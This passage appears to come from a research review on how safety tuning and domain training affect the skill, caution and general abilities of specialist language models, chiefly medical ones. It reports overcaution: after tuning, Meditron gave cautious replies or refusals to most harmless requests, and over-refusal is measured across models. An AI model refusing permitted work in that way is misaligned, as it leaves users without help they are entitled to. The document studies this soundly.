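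Medical models may need some of this caution. *CLINIC* (Ghosh, Sridhar and colleagues, 2025) gave 13 models difficult multiple-choice questions, told them to say when they were unsure, and measured how often each model said it was unsure instead of giving a wrong answer. In Russian, Vietnamese and Bengali, the three medical models scored between 40% and 42%, while the other ten scored between 71% and 95%. If safety tuning taught a medical model to say when it was unsure, most doctors would probably consider that an improvement, but the model would make fewer lucky guesses, and its accuracy could fall on an exam that counts non-answers as wrong.

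The objection is much weaker when the caution is indiscriminate. A skilled practitioner is more careful with some requests than with others, which suggests a simple measure:

*caution gap = share of harmful requests that get caution or refusal − share of harmless requests that do*

The published scores of Nghiem and colleagues allow an estimate of this gap, assuming that their test sample had the same mix of prompts as the full CARES test set. After one cycle of tuning, Meditron's share of cautious replies and refusals rose from about 73% to nearly 100% on harmful requests, and from 17% to 79% on harmless ones. Its caution gap therefore shrank from about 56 percentage points to about 21, which means that it became worse at judging when caution was needed. Mistral's gap stayed at about 56 or 57 points. Some harmless questions deserve a medical caveat, but probably not 79% of them.

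A model can be safe without this kind of overcaution. Nakao and Takemoto found almost no correlation (−0.10) across 72 models between violating medical ethics and refusing benign instructions, and the average over-refusal rate was only 11.9%. PolicyAlign's small effect on legitimate finance requests, described earlier, is consistent with this.

Deciding how much caution a case deserves is harder, even for specialists. In *OpenMTB-Audit*, Ashrafi, Luo and colleagues (2026) built 500 synthetic lung cancer cases, each with a proposed treatment for a model to assess. Hospitals discuss such proposals in molecular tumour boards, where specialists match drugs to a tumour's mutations. In 60 cases, the right label was "partially supported" because the drug suited the mutation but the patient's poor general condition or long treatment history called for an oncologist's review.

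GPT-4o and GPT-4o-mini, tested with several prompts each, missed this label in 83% to 100% of the 60 cases. Ashrafi and colleagues call every such miss over-refusal, but the term doesn't fit misses that were too lenient. With one prompt, GPT-4o labelled 29 of the cases "unsupported", which is too cautious, and 31 "supported", which is too lenient. Its overall safety score was still 90.1 out of 100. The test involved no tuning, but it shows that a model can score well overall while judging intermediate cases poorly.

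Two oncologists then labelled 50 of the cases. One agreed with every reference label, and the other agreed with 34. Of the 16 disagreements, 15 concerned whether there was enough information or whether a better treatment existed. In seven of them, one oncologist wanted missing details, such as earlier treatment, while the other accepted the molecular evidence. They agreed on 19 of the 20 unsupported treatments. Experts may therefore agree that an answer is wrong but disagree about whether it is too cautious. So a developer who wants to measure a change in caution needs several experts to judge each answer.

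The right amount of caution also depends on who is asking. PatientSafetyBench classifies personalised dosing advice as unlicensed medical practice, but a physician's rubric may award points for it, as the invented ramipril rubric did. If safety tuning removes that advice, the model's score rises on PatientSafetyBench and falls on such a rubric. Losing the advice would matter more to a hospital pharmacist than to the patient's son.

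A developer could settle much of this before tuning by asking practitioners which test requests from a particular kind of user deserve a full answer, an answer with warnings, or a refusal. The test set should include legitimate requests that sound risky. Ashrafi and colleagues mention one possible source, Health-ORSC-Bench (2026), which tests over-refusal and safe completion on health questions with both legitimate and harmful uses. If grades fall on requests that deserve a full answer, the model has lost skill. If they fall only where practitioners asked for warnings, the rubric may be penalising good practice.

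## Domain training runs tracked on exams and open answers together

Several studies have measured both exam accuracy and the quality of open answers as the same models went through further medical training. This training was usually meant to add skill rather than safety, so the results can't show how much skill models lose in safety tuning. They do show how each measure changes when a single model's knowledge or way of answering changes, and developers use the same measures to check for skill regression.

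### Med-PaLM: better answers, almost the same exam score

Google's Flan-PaLM, a general model with 540 billion parameters, answered 67.6% of MedQA questions correctly, over 17 points more than the previous best model. But in *Large language models encode clinical knowledge*, Singhal, Azizi and colleagues (2023) found that its long answers were poor. They had nine clinicians assess replies to 140 health questions from the public. One clinician assessed each reply without knowing its source.

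Singhal and colleagues then created Med-PaLM by tuning the model on 65 example answers written and vetted by clinicians. They left the model's weights unchanged and trained only a "soft prompt", a string of numbers placed in front of every question.

| Clinicians' verdict | Flan-PaLM | Med-PaLM | Answers by clinicians |
|---|---|---|---|
| In line with scientific consensus | 61.9% | 92.6% | 92.9% |
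| Could lead to harm | 29.7% | 5.9% | 5.7% |
| Omits important information | 47.6% | 15.3% | 11.1% |
| Contains wrong or inappropriate content | 16.1% | 18.7% | 1.4% |

*Towards Expert-Level Medical Question Answering with Large Language Models* (Singhal, Tu and colleagues, 2023) gives Med-PaLM's MedQA score as 67.2%, which is 0.4 points below Flan-PaLM's, or about five questions out of 1,273. The two scores come from different papers and the prompts may have differed, but the improvement that the clinicians saw did not appear in the exam scores.

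Since the weights were the same, the tuning must mostly have taught the model to use medical knowledge it already had. Safety tuning could do the reverse by keeping knowledge the model still has out of its replies, and the exam score would probably change just as little.

Experts rated Med-PaLM worse only on wrong content, which they found in about four more answers out of 140. That increase may be due to chance. Singhal, Azizi and colleagues suggest that Med-PaLM's answers were more detailed, which leaves fewer gaps but more room for mistakes.

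The next version, Med-PaLM 2, scored up to 86.5% on MedQA, and physicians preferred its answers to those of other physicians on eight of nine criteria. But Singhal, Tu and colleagues attribute the progress to a combination of a better base model, medical fine-tuning and new prompting methods, so these results don't show how fine-tuning alone affects either measure.

### Six models before and after medical fine-tuning

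*MeditronFO* offers a much broader comparison. A team at EPFL, a Swiss university, fine-tuned six general models on the same 534,000 medical examples, which included exam questions, patients' questions, short patient cases and questions based on clinical guidelines. Another model, gpt-oss-120b, wrote the answers. If a question had a known answer and gpt-oss-120b failed to reach it in eight attempts, the team discarded the example.

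The team tested each model before and after training on four medical exams, on HealthBench, and on AutoMOOVE, a new test in which automated judges choose between two answers. It also ran IFEval, which checks whether a model obeys explicit instructions such as a word limit. The figures below are changes in percentage points, except for the win rates.

| Model | Exam average | HealthBench | HealthBench, adjusted for length | AutoMOOVE win rate against the original | IFEval |
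|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Apertus-70B | +5.28 | +10.0 | +4.6 | 89.7% | −20.5 |
| OLMo-2-32B | +4.92 | +15.0 | +9.1 | 81.9% | +2.6 |
| Gemma-3-27B | +0.58 | +0.8 | −1.4 | 71.0% | −20.0 |
| EuroLLM-22B | +0.17 | +3.5 | −3.3 | 59.2% | −5.5 |
| EuroLLM-9B | −0.15 | +15.3 | +8.0 | 50.7% | −17.6 |
| Apertus-8B | +3.32 | +16.1 | +6.1 | 74.2% | −31.4 |

The exam average rose clearly for three models and barely changed for the other three, while HealthBench scores rose for all six. EuroLLM-9B's HealthBench score rose from 18.7% to 34.0%, but it did not improve on the exams.

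The changes in exam scores are partly due to how the models formatted their answers. The scoring program looked for a letter after the word "Answer" and marked the reply wrong if it found none. The original OLMo model failed this way on 6.4% of questions. When the team used a more flexible program, OLMo's gain shrank from 4.92 points to 1.66, and EuroLLM-9B's small loss became a gain of 1.70.

The HealthBench gains depend heavily on answer length, so whether the training improved the open answers depends on how much of the added text counts as padding. Apertus-8B's average answer tripled, from 1,644 characters to 5,023. The team subtracted 1.47 points for every 500 characters above 2,000, which left about half of the gain for four models and turned the other two gains into losses. But 1.47 is OpenAI's rate for HealthBench Professional, and its rate for HealthBench is 2.99. At that rate, Apertus-70B's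 gain of 10.0 points would become a loss of about 0.8, Apertus-8B's gain of 16.1 would become a loss of about 4, and only OLMo would keep a clear gain, of about three points. OpenAI estimated both rates from its own models, so they may not suit these six models.

For the four models with the largest gains on HealthBench, completeness scores rose by 19 to 32 points and accuracy scores by only four to seven. So tuning improved these models mainly by making their answers more complete. That is valuable to patients, but it is different from knowing more medicine. If safety tuning shortened a model's answers, completeness would probably be the first score to fall.

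### Automated preferences and the clinicians behind them

AutoMOOVE builds on MOOVE, a platform where clinicians write tricky cases and compare models' answers to them. The test has 516 cases. An automated judge compares each pair of answers in both orders, and if its choice changes with the order, the pair counts as a tie, worth half a win.

The win rates in the table come from a majority vote of three judges. The team checked this vote on 576 pairs of answers on which all the clinicians agreed, which were the easy cases. Its kappa with the clinicians was 0.564, or 0.718 without ties. On all 1,325 pairs that at least two clinicians had reviewed, the best single judge had a kappa of 0.361 with the clinicians' most common verdict. An individual clinician's kappa with the others was only 0.309, so the judge did rather well on a task where doctors themselves disagree. GPT-5.6 Sol agreed with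 the clinicians less than any open judge the team tried did, so a more capable model isn't always a better judge.

Only three of the 1,325 pairs included an answer from one of the newly tuned models, so this check can't show whether the judges are biased toward those models' style.

The best judge agreed least with the clinicians on which answer was safer, with a kappa of 0.311, compared with 0.574 to 0.606 for clinical soundness, fit to the context, appropriate confidence and clarity. The clinicians also agreed poorly with each other on safety, with a kappa of 0.306. Kappa tends to be low when most pairs of answers are equally safe, so these figures may overstate the disagreement. Even so, a developer who wants to know whether safety tuning made medical answers safer shouldn't rely on this judge.

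The measures diverged widely for the Gemma model. Its exam average barely moved, its HealthBench score rose slightly without the length adjustment but fell with it, and the judges preferred it to the original 71% of the time. Length doesn't explain the preference, because the best judge still preferred it 69.8% of the time when the answers were of similar length. Its IFEval score, however, dropped from 74.7% to 54.7%. Doctors would probably notice that drop if they asked for a summary in a fixed format, but judges had little reason to notice it when comparing answers to clinical cases.

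The average of IFEval and two general knowledge and reasoning tests fell by 5.9 to 13.4 points for four of the six models, mostly because IFEval scores dropped. Some of that loss came from the style of the training answers, since the two Apertus models lost about a third less on IFEval when a different model wrote those answers. EuroLLM-22B seemed to gain 16.2 points on MMLU-Pro, but the scoring program couldn't read the format of 40.7% of the original model's answers.

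### Eight models at 18 checkpoints

A before-and-after test can't show whether knowledge and answering style change at the same speed. In *When Does Continual Pre-Training Help?*, Doll, Schulze Buschhoff and colleagues (2026) tracked both during training. They continued pretraining eight Qwen chat models, with 0.5 to 8 billion parameters, on up to 9.5 billion tokens of German medical web text. They saved 18 checkpoints of each model and blended each checkpoint's weights with the original model's so that the blended model could still hold a conversation.

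At each checkpoint they measured accuracy on German versions of MedQA and three medical subjects from MMLU. The model also answered 216 open-ended medical requests, and GPT-5-mini chose between its answers and the original model's. Doll and colleagues then fitted a curve to each model's scores on each measure, where *x* is the number of training tokens:

*score(x) = start + (ceiling − start) × (1 − e^(−x/τ))*

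The score reaches 90% of its total gain at *x* = τ × ln 10, or about 2.3τ, so a larger τ means slower progress. The median was 1.7 billion tokens for the preference scores and 3.5 billion for exam accuracy.

The gap was widest for the smallest Qwen3 model, which needed 1.18 billion tokens on preferences and 6.30 billion on exams. By the fitted curves, a developer who stopped training when this model's preference score was 90% of the way to its ceiling would have gotten only about 35% of the possible exam gain.

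The evidence for a general pattern is only suggestive. Two of the eight exam curves were too flat or noisy to use. In five of the remaining six models, preferences levelled off earlier than exam scores. The *p*-value was 0.06, above the usual 0.05 threshold, but with six models this test can't give a value below 0.03 even if all six show the same pattern. The size of the delay is much less certain than its direction. The median difference within a model was 1.5 billion tokens, with a 95% interval from −0.3 to 3.9 billion.

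To find out what influenced the judge's verdicts, Doll and colleagues had GPT-5-mini score the same answers from one to five on separate qualities. Helpfulness, clarity and engagement improved early in training and then levelled off. Factuality kept rising until the end and closely followed the exam curves, most visibly in the Qwen2.5 models with 3 and 7 billion parameters. All the scores changed less in the Qwen3 models.

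They also compared how often each checkpoint and its original model used each token, which requires no judge. Most of the change in token use happened within the first two billion training tokens, close to the point where preferences levelled off. The models learned the style of German medical writing first and more of the facts later.

The same judge apparently detected the later gains when asked about factuality, but its overall preferences barely reflected them, so part of the problem is the question the judge was asked. But no doctor checked GPT-5-mini's scores. Doll and colleagues chose it because it agreed with GPT-5.4, a stronger model. They also didn't test refusals.

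They conclude that preference scores alone are a poor guide to whether a model has finished adapting or is ready for use. This is the strongest argument for keeping exams. If safety tuning removed some medical knowledge but left the model fluent, a preference judge might not notice the loss, while the model's score on a large exam would probably drop.

General abilities held up better than in *MeditronFO*. All eight blended models matched or beat their originals on the average of five general tests in German. Blending seems to have helped, since Qwen3-4B's score on school mathematics problems fell from 71.2% to 57.9% after the medical training, then rose to 72.2% once its weights were blended with the original's. But none of the five tests measured how well the models follow detailed instructions, the ability that declined most in the EPFL models.

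### Do rubric scores follow knowledge?

Doll and colleagues also scored every checkpoint on 180 HealthBench conversations, most of them machine-translated into German. Only the two models with the clearest exam gains finished with higher scores than their originals. The researchers take this as a sign that physicians' rubrics reward facts more than style.

These scores only weakly support the idea, though it is plausible because rubric scores depend on specific content. The larger model's score rose from about 15.5% to 18%. In *MeditronFO*, a HealthBench score based on 5,000 conversations had a margin of error of about one point, which implies about five points for 180 conversations. Using the same conversations at every checkpoint would narrow that somewhat, but the 2.5-point rise could still be noise.

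Some of the full HealthBench results from EPFL also show the opposite pattern. EuroLLM-9B gained 15.3 points on HealthBench with almost no change on the exams. MedGemma-27B, Google's medical version of Gemma-3-27B, scored 7.3 points higher than Gemma on the exams and 0.6 points lower on HealthBench. A likely explanation is that a rubric rewards facts only if they appear in the answer. The EPFL models were trained on long, thorough answers, so they could gain points by including more of the facts they had learned before that training. The German training used web text rather than model answers, so it was less likely to make the Qwen models' answers more thorough.

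### Accuracy and confidence on the Spanish residency exam

An exam can also show changes in a model's confidence. Fernandez-de-Retana and colleagues gave Gemma-3-27B and MedGemma-27B the same 1,552 questions from the Spanish residency exam and measured confidence as the probability of the chosen option. MedGemma got 73.5% right and Gemma 75.8%. MedGemma's average confidence was also lower, about 94% compared with 99%, so it was somewhat less overconfident.

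That might look like better judgment, but MedGemma was no better at knowing which of its answers were wrong. The usual measure of this is:

*AUROC = chance that a random right answer has higher confidence than a random wrong one*

A value of 0.5 means that confidence is unrelated to correctness, and both models scored about 0.80. MedGemma's confidence had fallen on right and wrong answers alike. Meditron showed similarly indiscriminate caution after safety tuning. A developer who sees confidence fall after tuning should therefore check whether it fell more on wrong answers than on right ones.

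MedGemma's lower accuracy is surprising because it gained 7.3 points on the EPFL team's exams. Those exams were in English, and the models wrote out their answers instead of being scored on option probabilities, so either difference could explain the conflicting results. The fictional-organ exam described earlier showed a similar pattern, with medical models beating their base model in English but not in French. On the 2025 Spanish exam, held after both models were released, the two were about equally accurate, though the exam had only 194 questions. A specialist model that will work in Spanish needs a Spanish exam before and after safety tuning, because an English exam could miss a loss or suggest one that Spanish-speaking users wouldn't notice.

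### Which open-ended scores follow facts and which follow style?

The EPFL team separated the measures more directly by training Apertus-70B again without the public medical questions, which had supplied over a third of the examples. The resulting model scored 3.4 points lower on the exam average and 3.0 points lower on HealthBench than the model trained on everything. But its win rate against the original Apertus, as scored by the best judge, barely changed, falling from 89.1% to 88.1%.

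A win rate that high leaves little room to show a difference, but the smaller Apertus-8B gave a similar result. Without the public questions, its exam average fell by 2.2 points, while its win rate fell from 75.3% to 74.5%. When the team instead removed the invented patient cases, which resemble the AutoMOOVE test, the exam average fell by only 0.4 points and the win rate dropped to 71.3%. The 70B model did not clearly show this second effect.

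Some of the drop in exam accuracy could come from getting worse at exam questions rather than at medicine. The 70B model's lower HealthBench score suggests that it also lost some medical ability, because HealthBench has no answer options.

Overall preferences also did not reflect a large difference in exam scores between two finished models. MedGemma scored 6.7 points higher on the exams than the EPFL version of Gemma, and their answers on AutoMOOVE were almost equal in length. The judges still favoured the EPFL version, with a win rate of 57.1%.

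Of the open-ended measures in these studies, separate factuality scores track exam knowledge most closely, though the evidence comes from one automated judge and one family of models. HealthBench totals depend on both what the model knows and how much of it the model writes down. HealthBench's accuracy criteria should reflect factual knowledge better than its completeness criteria. An automated judge's overall preference depends mostly on style and presentation, and can stay about the same while knowledge rises or falls.

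Doctors' own preferences may be more sensitive to facts. The medical experts who marked the Polish exam answers caught clinical errors that an automated grader missed. None of these training studies had doctors compare a model's answers before and after a known loss of knowledge, so nobody has yet measured how much better doctors would detect that loss.

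## Forgetting of general abilities

Domain training and safety tuning both change weights that a model also uses for arithmetic, following instructions and checking its own work. A plot of professional skill against safety can hide a loss in these general abilities, because neither axis measures them.

### Two models at the same point on the plot

In this invented example, a developer tunes one financial specialist for safety in two different ways.

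| Invented model | Skill: exam accuracy | Safety: harmful requests declined | General: instructions followed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before safety tuning | 80% | 60% | 85% |
| Version A | 80% | 95% | 84% |
| Version B | 80% | 95% | 62% |

Versions A and B differ in how reliably they follow instructions, but on a plot of skill against safety they sit at the same point and both look like a pure improvement. Suppose an analyst asks for a valuation memo and gives five instructions, such as which growth rate to assume and which currency to use. If each version follows each instruction independently at the rate in the table, version A follows all five in 42% of memos and version B in only 9%.

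### Why new training damages old abilities

Supervised fine-tuning trains a model on text that it didn't write and often wouldn't write. Suppose the model gives "potassium" a 98% probability of being the next word, but the doctor's answer in the training data has "K+", which the model gives 1%. Both are correct, so the model learns no medicine from the difference, yet training pushes hard against the probabilities it learned from a huge amount of earlier text.

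Diao, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Entropy-Adaptive Fine-Tuning*, call such cases "confident conflicts" and argue that they cause most forgetting. They identify them with entropy, which is low when a model puts nearly all its probability on a few tokens:

*H = −(sum over possible tokens of p × log p)*

When they ignored training tokens that were in the lowest 15% for both entropy and probability, forgetting almost disappeared on their tests. Ignoring tokens altogether also throws away useful lessons, so their final method only reduces each token's influence:

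*loss for one token = −(H / log 20) × log p(correct token)*

Here *H* is calculated over the 20 most probable tokens, so its maximum is log 20. If the remaining 1% of probability in the potassium example goes to a single other word, the token's weight is about 0.04, and its loss falls from 4.6 to 0.17. If the model considers ten words equally likely and one of them is correct, the weight is 0.77, so the model still learns almost as much from that token as it would without the weighting.

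A second explanation concerns how far training moves the model as a whole. Shenfeld, Pari and Agrawal (2025), in *RL's Razor*, measured this shift on the new task:

*shift = average over the new task's prompts of KL(original model ‖ tuned model)*

In one experiment, a small network trained on images of digits and clothing, then continued with the digits alone. It had to tell even digits from odd ones, and any even digit counted as a correct label for an image of an even digit. The size of the shift accounted for 96% of the variation in how much the network forgot about clothing. In language models it accounted for 71%, so the shift predicts forgetting well but leaves a fair amount unexplained.

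The digit experiment also separated the effect of the training method from that of the training answers. Reinforcement learning, which rewards a model's own correct answers, caused less forgetting than supervised training on arbitrary correct labels. But when Shenfeld and colleagues chose the correct labels closest to the network's existing answers, supervised training caused even less forgetting than reinforcement learning. The two explanations are compatible, since an answer far from the model's own is likely to contain many confident conflicts.

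### On-policy training, replay and merging

On-policy training uses replies that the model generates during training. The model already assigns these replies fairly high probability, so training on them rarely has to overturn a confident prediction. *Retaining by Doing* (Chen, Razin and colleagues, 2025) compared training methods on Llama and Qwen models with up to 8 billion parameters. Reinforcement learning improved performance on the target task with little loss on other tasks, while supervised training caused much more forgetting. Lowering the learning rate reduced the forgetting from supervised training, but the models then learned less of the target task.

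Training on replies that the original model had written beforehand wasn't enough to prevent forgetting. Generating new replies at the start of each pass through the data reduced forgetting substantially and took less computation than generating them at every step. PolicyAlign, described earlier, also trains on the model's own replies, which may help explain why it mostly preserved MMLU-Pro and MATH500 scores.

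Adding an explicit penalty for moving away from the original model is less dependable. In Diao and colleagues' mathematics experiments, such a penalty reduced forgetting in one of three models and slightly increased it in the other two.

Replay mixes general examples into the new training data. An update that damages an old ability then raises the training loss, which pushes the weights back. Developers of specialist models often lack the original training data, so Bansal and Sanghavi (2026), in *Context-Free Synthetic Data Mitigates Forgetting*, had the original model write its own replay text. They gave it an empty prompt containing only the marker that begins a text, then trained on:

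*loss = average of −log p(answer | question) on new examples + λ × average of −log p(text) on the original model's text*

If the model's text is a fair sample of everything it might write, minimising the second term is equivalent to minimising the KL divergence from the original model to the new one. The setting λ determines the term's weight.

Merging combines two sets of weights after training:

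*merged weights = α × original weights + (1 − α) × tuned weights*

Merging can undo part of the shift while keeping much of what the model learned. *A Comprehensive Survey on Trustworthiness in Reasoning with Large Language Models* (2025) describes an earlier comparison in which merging reduced the losses from human-feedback training the most. Merging also restored the mathematics score of one of the German medical models discussed earlier.

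### What medical training did to general abilities

Diao and colleagues tested their method by training Qwen3-4B-Thinking, a reasoning model, on medical problems. The scores below are averages over three runs. IFEval tests instruction following, and CLUEWSC tests whether a model can work out what a Chinese pronoun refers to.

| Version | Medical exam average | MMLU | IFEval | CLUEWSC | General average |
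|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 72.6 | 79.3 | 85.0 | 94.1 | 86.1 |
| Standard fine-tuning | 73.6 | 78.3 | 75.3 | 90.4 | 81.3 |
| Entropy-adaptive fine-tuning | 73.7 | 80.1 | 81.7 | 91.8 | 84.5 |

Standard training raised the average medical score by one point and lowered the average general score by 4.8. The new method matched the medical gain and avoided two thirds of the general loss. It sometimes prevents less of the loss. After mathematics training, a GLM model with 9 billion parameters lost 3.9 points on the general tests with the new method and 6.0 with standard training.

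The method may also suit medical training better than safety tuning. It preserves whatever a model is confident about, including its mistakes, and Diao and colleagues advise against using it to override existing beliefs. A specialist model that readily answers harmful requests is confident in the behaviour that safety tuning should change, so the method might weaken the updates the developer wants.

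Bansal and Sanghavi trained R1-Distill-Llama-8B, another reasoning model, on about 32,000 medical questions with worked reasoning. AIME is a mathematics competition, and GPQA-Diamond is a science test. The last column shows how often the model wrote "Wait" in a reply to a medical question, a rough measure of how often it stopped to correct itself.

| Version | MedQA | AIME | GPQA-Diamond | Self-corrections per reply |
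|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 47.8% | 45.0% | 49.0% | 4.89 |
| Standard fine-tuning | 56.1% | 35.8% | 43.4% | 2.37 |
| Merged with the original, half and half | 59.8% | 40.0% | 43.9% | 3.75 |
| Replay of the original model's text | 59.1% | 51.7% | 44.4% | 4.22 |

Medical training improved the medical exam score but worsened mathematics performance and halved the number of self-corrections. The AIME figures are noisy because that year's competition had only 30 problems, and the loss was about three problems. Replay raised the AIME score above its level before medical training but recovered little of the loss in science.

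Both remedies also produced a higher medical score than standard fine-tuning. Bansal and Sanghavi suggest that medical exam questions require self-correction, so a model that still corrects itself can make better use of its new knowledge. If they are right, the standard model's eight-point gain on MedQA hid a loss of reasoning that kept the score from rising further.

Replay can fail if the data are badly chosen. When Bansal and Sanghavi taught a small model mathematics, adding a sample of its original training text recovered only about a fifth of the lost general score and halved the mathematics score. Adding text the model had generated itself recovered about four fifths of the general loss and barely lowered the mathematics score.

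Paramkusham found another failure after training three small models in health, law and finance. One strategy was to replay conversations from a public preference dataset to preserve safety. With this replay, the share of harmful requests that Gemma-2 2B failed to refuse was 45 percentage points higher than after medical training alone. Most of the replayed conversations were helpful answers rather than refusals, and training Gemma on similar conversations alone raised that share from 1.5% to 24.5%. Replay evidently protects only the abilities shown in its examples.

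The same study shows that forgetting depends on both the model and the profession. On TruthfulQA, which measures how much probability a model gives to true answers rather than common misconceptions, Gemma's original score of 0.531 fell by 0.056 to 0.069 after training in health or finance, but by at most 0.016 after training in law. Llama 3.2 1B gained about 0.02 after training in law or finance and lost about as much after training in health. Developers therefore can't assume that a training recipe that preserved one specialist model's general abilities will preserve another's.

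### Reasoning lost to safety tuning

Safety tuning can cause much larger losses than these. In *Safety Tax*, Huang, Hu and colleagues (2025) trained the reasoning model s1.1-32B for five passes over 1,000 safety examples. The examples came from either DirectRefusal, which pairs harmful questions with a short, fixed line of reasoning and a refusal, or SafeChain, which contains long chains of reasoning.

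| Version | AIME | GPQA | MATH500 | Average | Harmful replies |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before reasoning training | 16.67% | 40.40% | 65.20% | 40.76% | 16.7% |
| Before safety tuning | 40.00% | 58.59% | 91.60% | 63.40% | 60.4% |
| After DirectRefusal | 13.33% | 35.35% | 48.80% | 32.49% | 0.8% |
| After SafeChain | 30.00% | 51.52% | 87.40% | 56.31% | 30.8% |

DirectRefusal almost eliminated harmful replies but halved average reasoning accuracy. The model scored lower on all three tests than it had before its reasoning training. SafeChain lowered accuracy by only seven points, but almost a third of replies to harmful questions were still harmful.

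The model may have learned to stop reasoning early, since every DirectRefusal example contained only a short chain of reasoning. If so, some of the loss could be easy to reverse. *Awakening the Sleeping Agent* (2026) describes a model that lost its general ability to use software tools after heavy training in formal mathematics. Just 100 examples of tool use within mathematics restored much of that ability. Nobody tried a similar repair in the *Safety Tax* experiment.

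Huang and colleagues conclude that the trade-off between safety and reasoning seems unavoidable when safety tuning follows reasoning training, but their results vary too much to support this. DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-32B lost only one point on GPQA after SafeChain training, although it became only modestly safer. Huang and colleagues suggest that the loss was small because a related DeepSeek model had written the SafeChain examples, which fits the evidence that familiar text causes less forgetting. LIMO-32B lost eight points on GPQA and became no safer.

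Later methods avoid much of the loss. Niu, Xiao and colleagues (2025), in *Mitigating the Safety Alignment Tax with Null-Space Constrained Policy Optimization*, restrict the directions in which safety training can change the weights. They run 1,000 examples of common sense, mathematics and code through the original model and record the inputs *K* that reach each layer. If the layer has weights *W*, they allow only changes Δ for which:

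*ΔK = 0, so (W + Δ)K = WK*

The layer then gives the same output as before for the general examples, while its output for harmful requests can change. In practice, the outputs for the general examples match only approximately, because very few directions have exactly zero effect on them.

The table compares this method, NSPO, with another safety-tuning method, W-DOOR, on Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct. GSM8K contains school math problems, and AlpacaEval compares replies to everyday instructions.

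| Version | Successful harmful requests (HarmBench) | MMLU | MATH | GSM8K | AlpacaEval |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before safety tuning | 13.8% | 71.7% | 74.8% | 81.7% | 94.4% |
| W-DOOR | 0.5% | 70.3% | 37.2% | 57.9% | 76.0% |
| NSPO | 0.5% | 71.7% | 75.1% | 82.0% | 94.3% |

These two tuned models are a real version of the invented pair above. They tie on this safety test and differ by less than two points on MMLU, but one has lost half its MATH score. W-DOOR lowered a Llama model's MATH score less, from 27.6% to 20.1%, so the Qwen result may be partly due to settings that didn't suit the Qwen model.

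Niu and colleagues tested ordinary chat models, so their results don't show that NSPO would prevent the losses that Huang and colleagues found in reasoning models. They also didn't test for over-refusal. Protecting a larger number of general examples preserved abilities better but made the models less safe, because it left fewer directions open to safety training. A developer tuning a legal or medical specialist could include contracts or consultations among the protected examples, but would have to check how much this reduces safety.

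Researchers have tried other remedies on reasoning models. *Mitigating Safety Tax via Distribution-Grounded Refinement in Large Reasoning Models* (2026) lists safety examples with shorter reasoning and a method that freezes the weights most important for reasoning. *SAVeR²* (2026) selects moderately difficult safety examples and trains with verifiable rewards.

### How general losses become professional ones

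Professional work depends on general abilities, such as following instructions, even when an exam doesn't test them. Analysts often estimate the value of a business by dividing next year's cash flow by the difference between the discount rate and the growth rate. With a cash flow of $10 million, a discount rate of 8% and growth of 3%, the business is worth $200 million. If the client specifies 3% growth but the model defaults to 2%, the answer is $167 million, which is $33 million too low. The same model would still pick the correct formula on an exam.

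Weaker self-correction could do similar damage in a consultation. A model might first suggest ibuprofen for a patient's sore back, then reread his message and find that he takes ramipril and has kidney disease. Ibuprofen could harm his kidneys and raise his potassium further. A model that checks its drafts half as often will miss more details like these, even if it has learned that ibuprofen and ramipril interact.

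*CapTrack* (2026) measured which abilities models lost after training on legal material. Supervised training reduced their ability to cite and attribute sources by 4.6% to 8.2% across three model families, mainly because their citations became less accurate. The Llama models also became 9.2% worse at producing the requested output format. A lawyer would have to check every reference in a contract or brief drafted by such a model, which removes much of the benefit of using it.

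Expert graders could catch all three failures if their test cases required these abilities, but a short question about back pain from a patient with no other illnesses would not test self-correction. General tests are useful partly because they can cover abilities that a small set of professional cases leaves out.

### Checking general abilities without another exam

Many of the tests that developers use to check for forgetting are multiple-choice exams, which share the limitations of medical and legal exams. After the medical training that Diao and colleagues ran, scores fell by one point on MMLU and almost ten on IFEval. Adding three more exams that each fell by one point would have reduced the average loss from 4.8 points to 2.9, although the model would have been no better at following instructions. Adding such exams could just as easily obscure the IFEval drops of 17.6 to 31.4 points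 in four of the *MeditronFO* models.

Doll and colleagues found no catastrophic forgetting, but four of the five general tests they used are multiple-choice, so the result is better evidence about knowledge and reasoning than about written work. Paramkusham used a form of TruthfulQA that also scores a fixed list of answers. A model that gives less probability to the true answers may or may not write more falsehoods.

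A harder exam can detect some losses that an easier one misses. W-DOOR barely changed Qwen's MMLU score but lowered its score on SuperGPQA, a much harder knowledge test, from 27.7% to 18.6%. Even a hard exam can't show whether a model still follows a requested format, so a developer also needs some tests that require the model to produce the work itself.

*MEDIC* (Kanithi, Christophe and colleagues, 2024) includes tests of general abilities alongside medical exams and safety checks. It uses GSM8K and AIME as controls for mathematical reasoning and IFEval as a control for instruction following. If a medical model's exam scores rise while its scores on these controls fall, the drop is a sign that the training weakened its general abilities.

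*MEDIC* also contains clinical tasks that draw on the same abilities. MedCalc has about 1,000 patient notes, from which a model must calculate doses, risk scores and other quantities, with a 5% tolerance for continuous values. In EHRSQL, a model turns questions about health records into database queries, which a program then runs. The table compares a medical model with a general one of similar size. The harmfulness rating runs from 1, a full refusal of a harmful request, to 5, full compliance.

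| Measure | Med42-v2-8B (medical) | Qwen3-8B (general) |
|---|---|---|
| MedQA | 63% | 64% |
| MedMCQA | 61% | 60% |
| Harmfulness rating | 1.42 | 1.35 |
| MedCalc | 15.0% | 34.8% |
| EHRSQL | 23.2% | 41.5% |
| Detecting errors in clinical notes | 39.5% | 27.6% |

Med42 and Qwen3-8B nearly tied on both exams and on safety, but Qwen3-8B got more than twice as many clinical calculations right. Med42 was better at detecting errors, so a single general score would also have hidden differences between the models. They come from different families, so medical training may not have caused the calculation gap.

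General mathematics tests can't fully replace tests of clinical calculation. Kanithi and colleagues found that models at the top of the AIME ranking didn't always do as well on MedCalc, where they first had to find the right numbers in a patient's notes. A developer checking whether safety tuning has damaged a specialist medical model should therefore run both kinds of test on the model before and after tuning.
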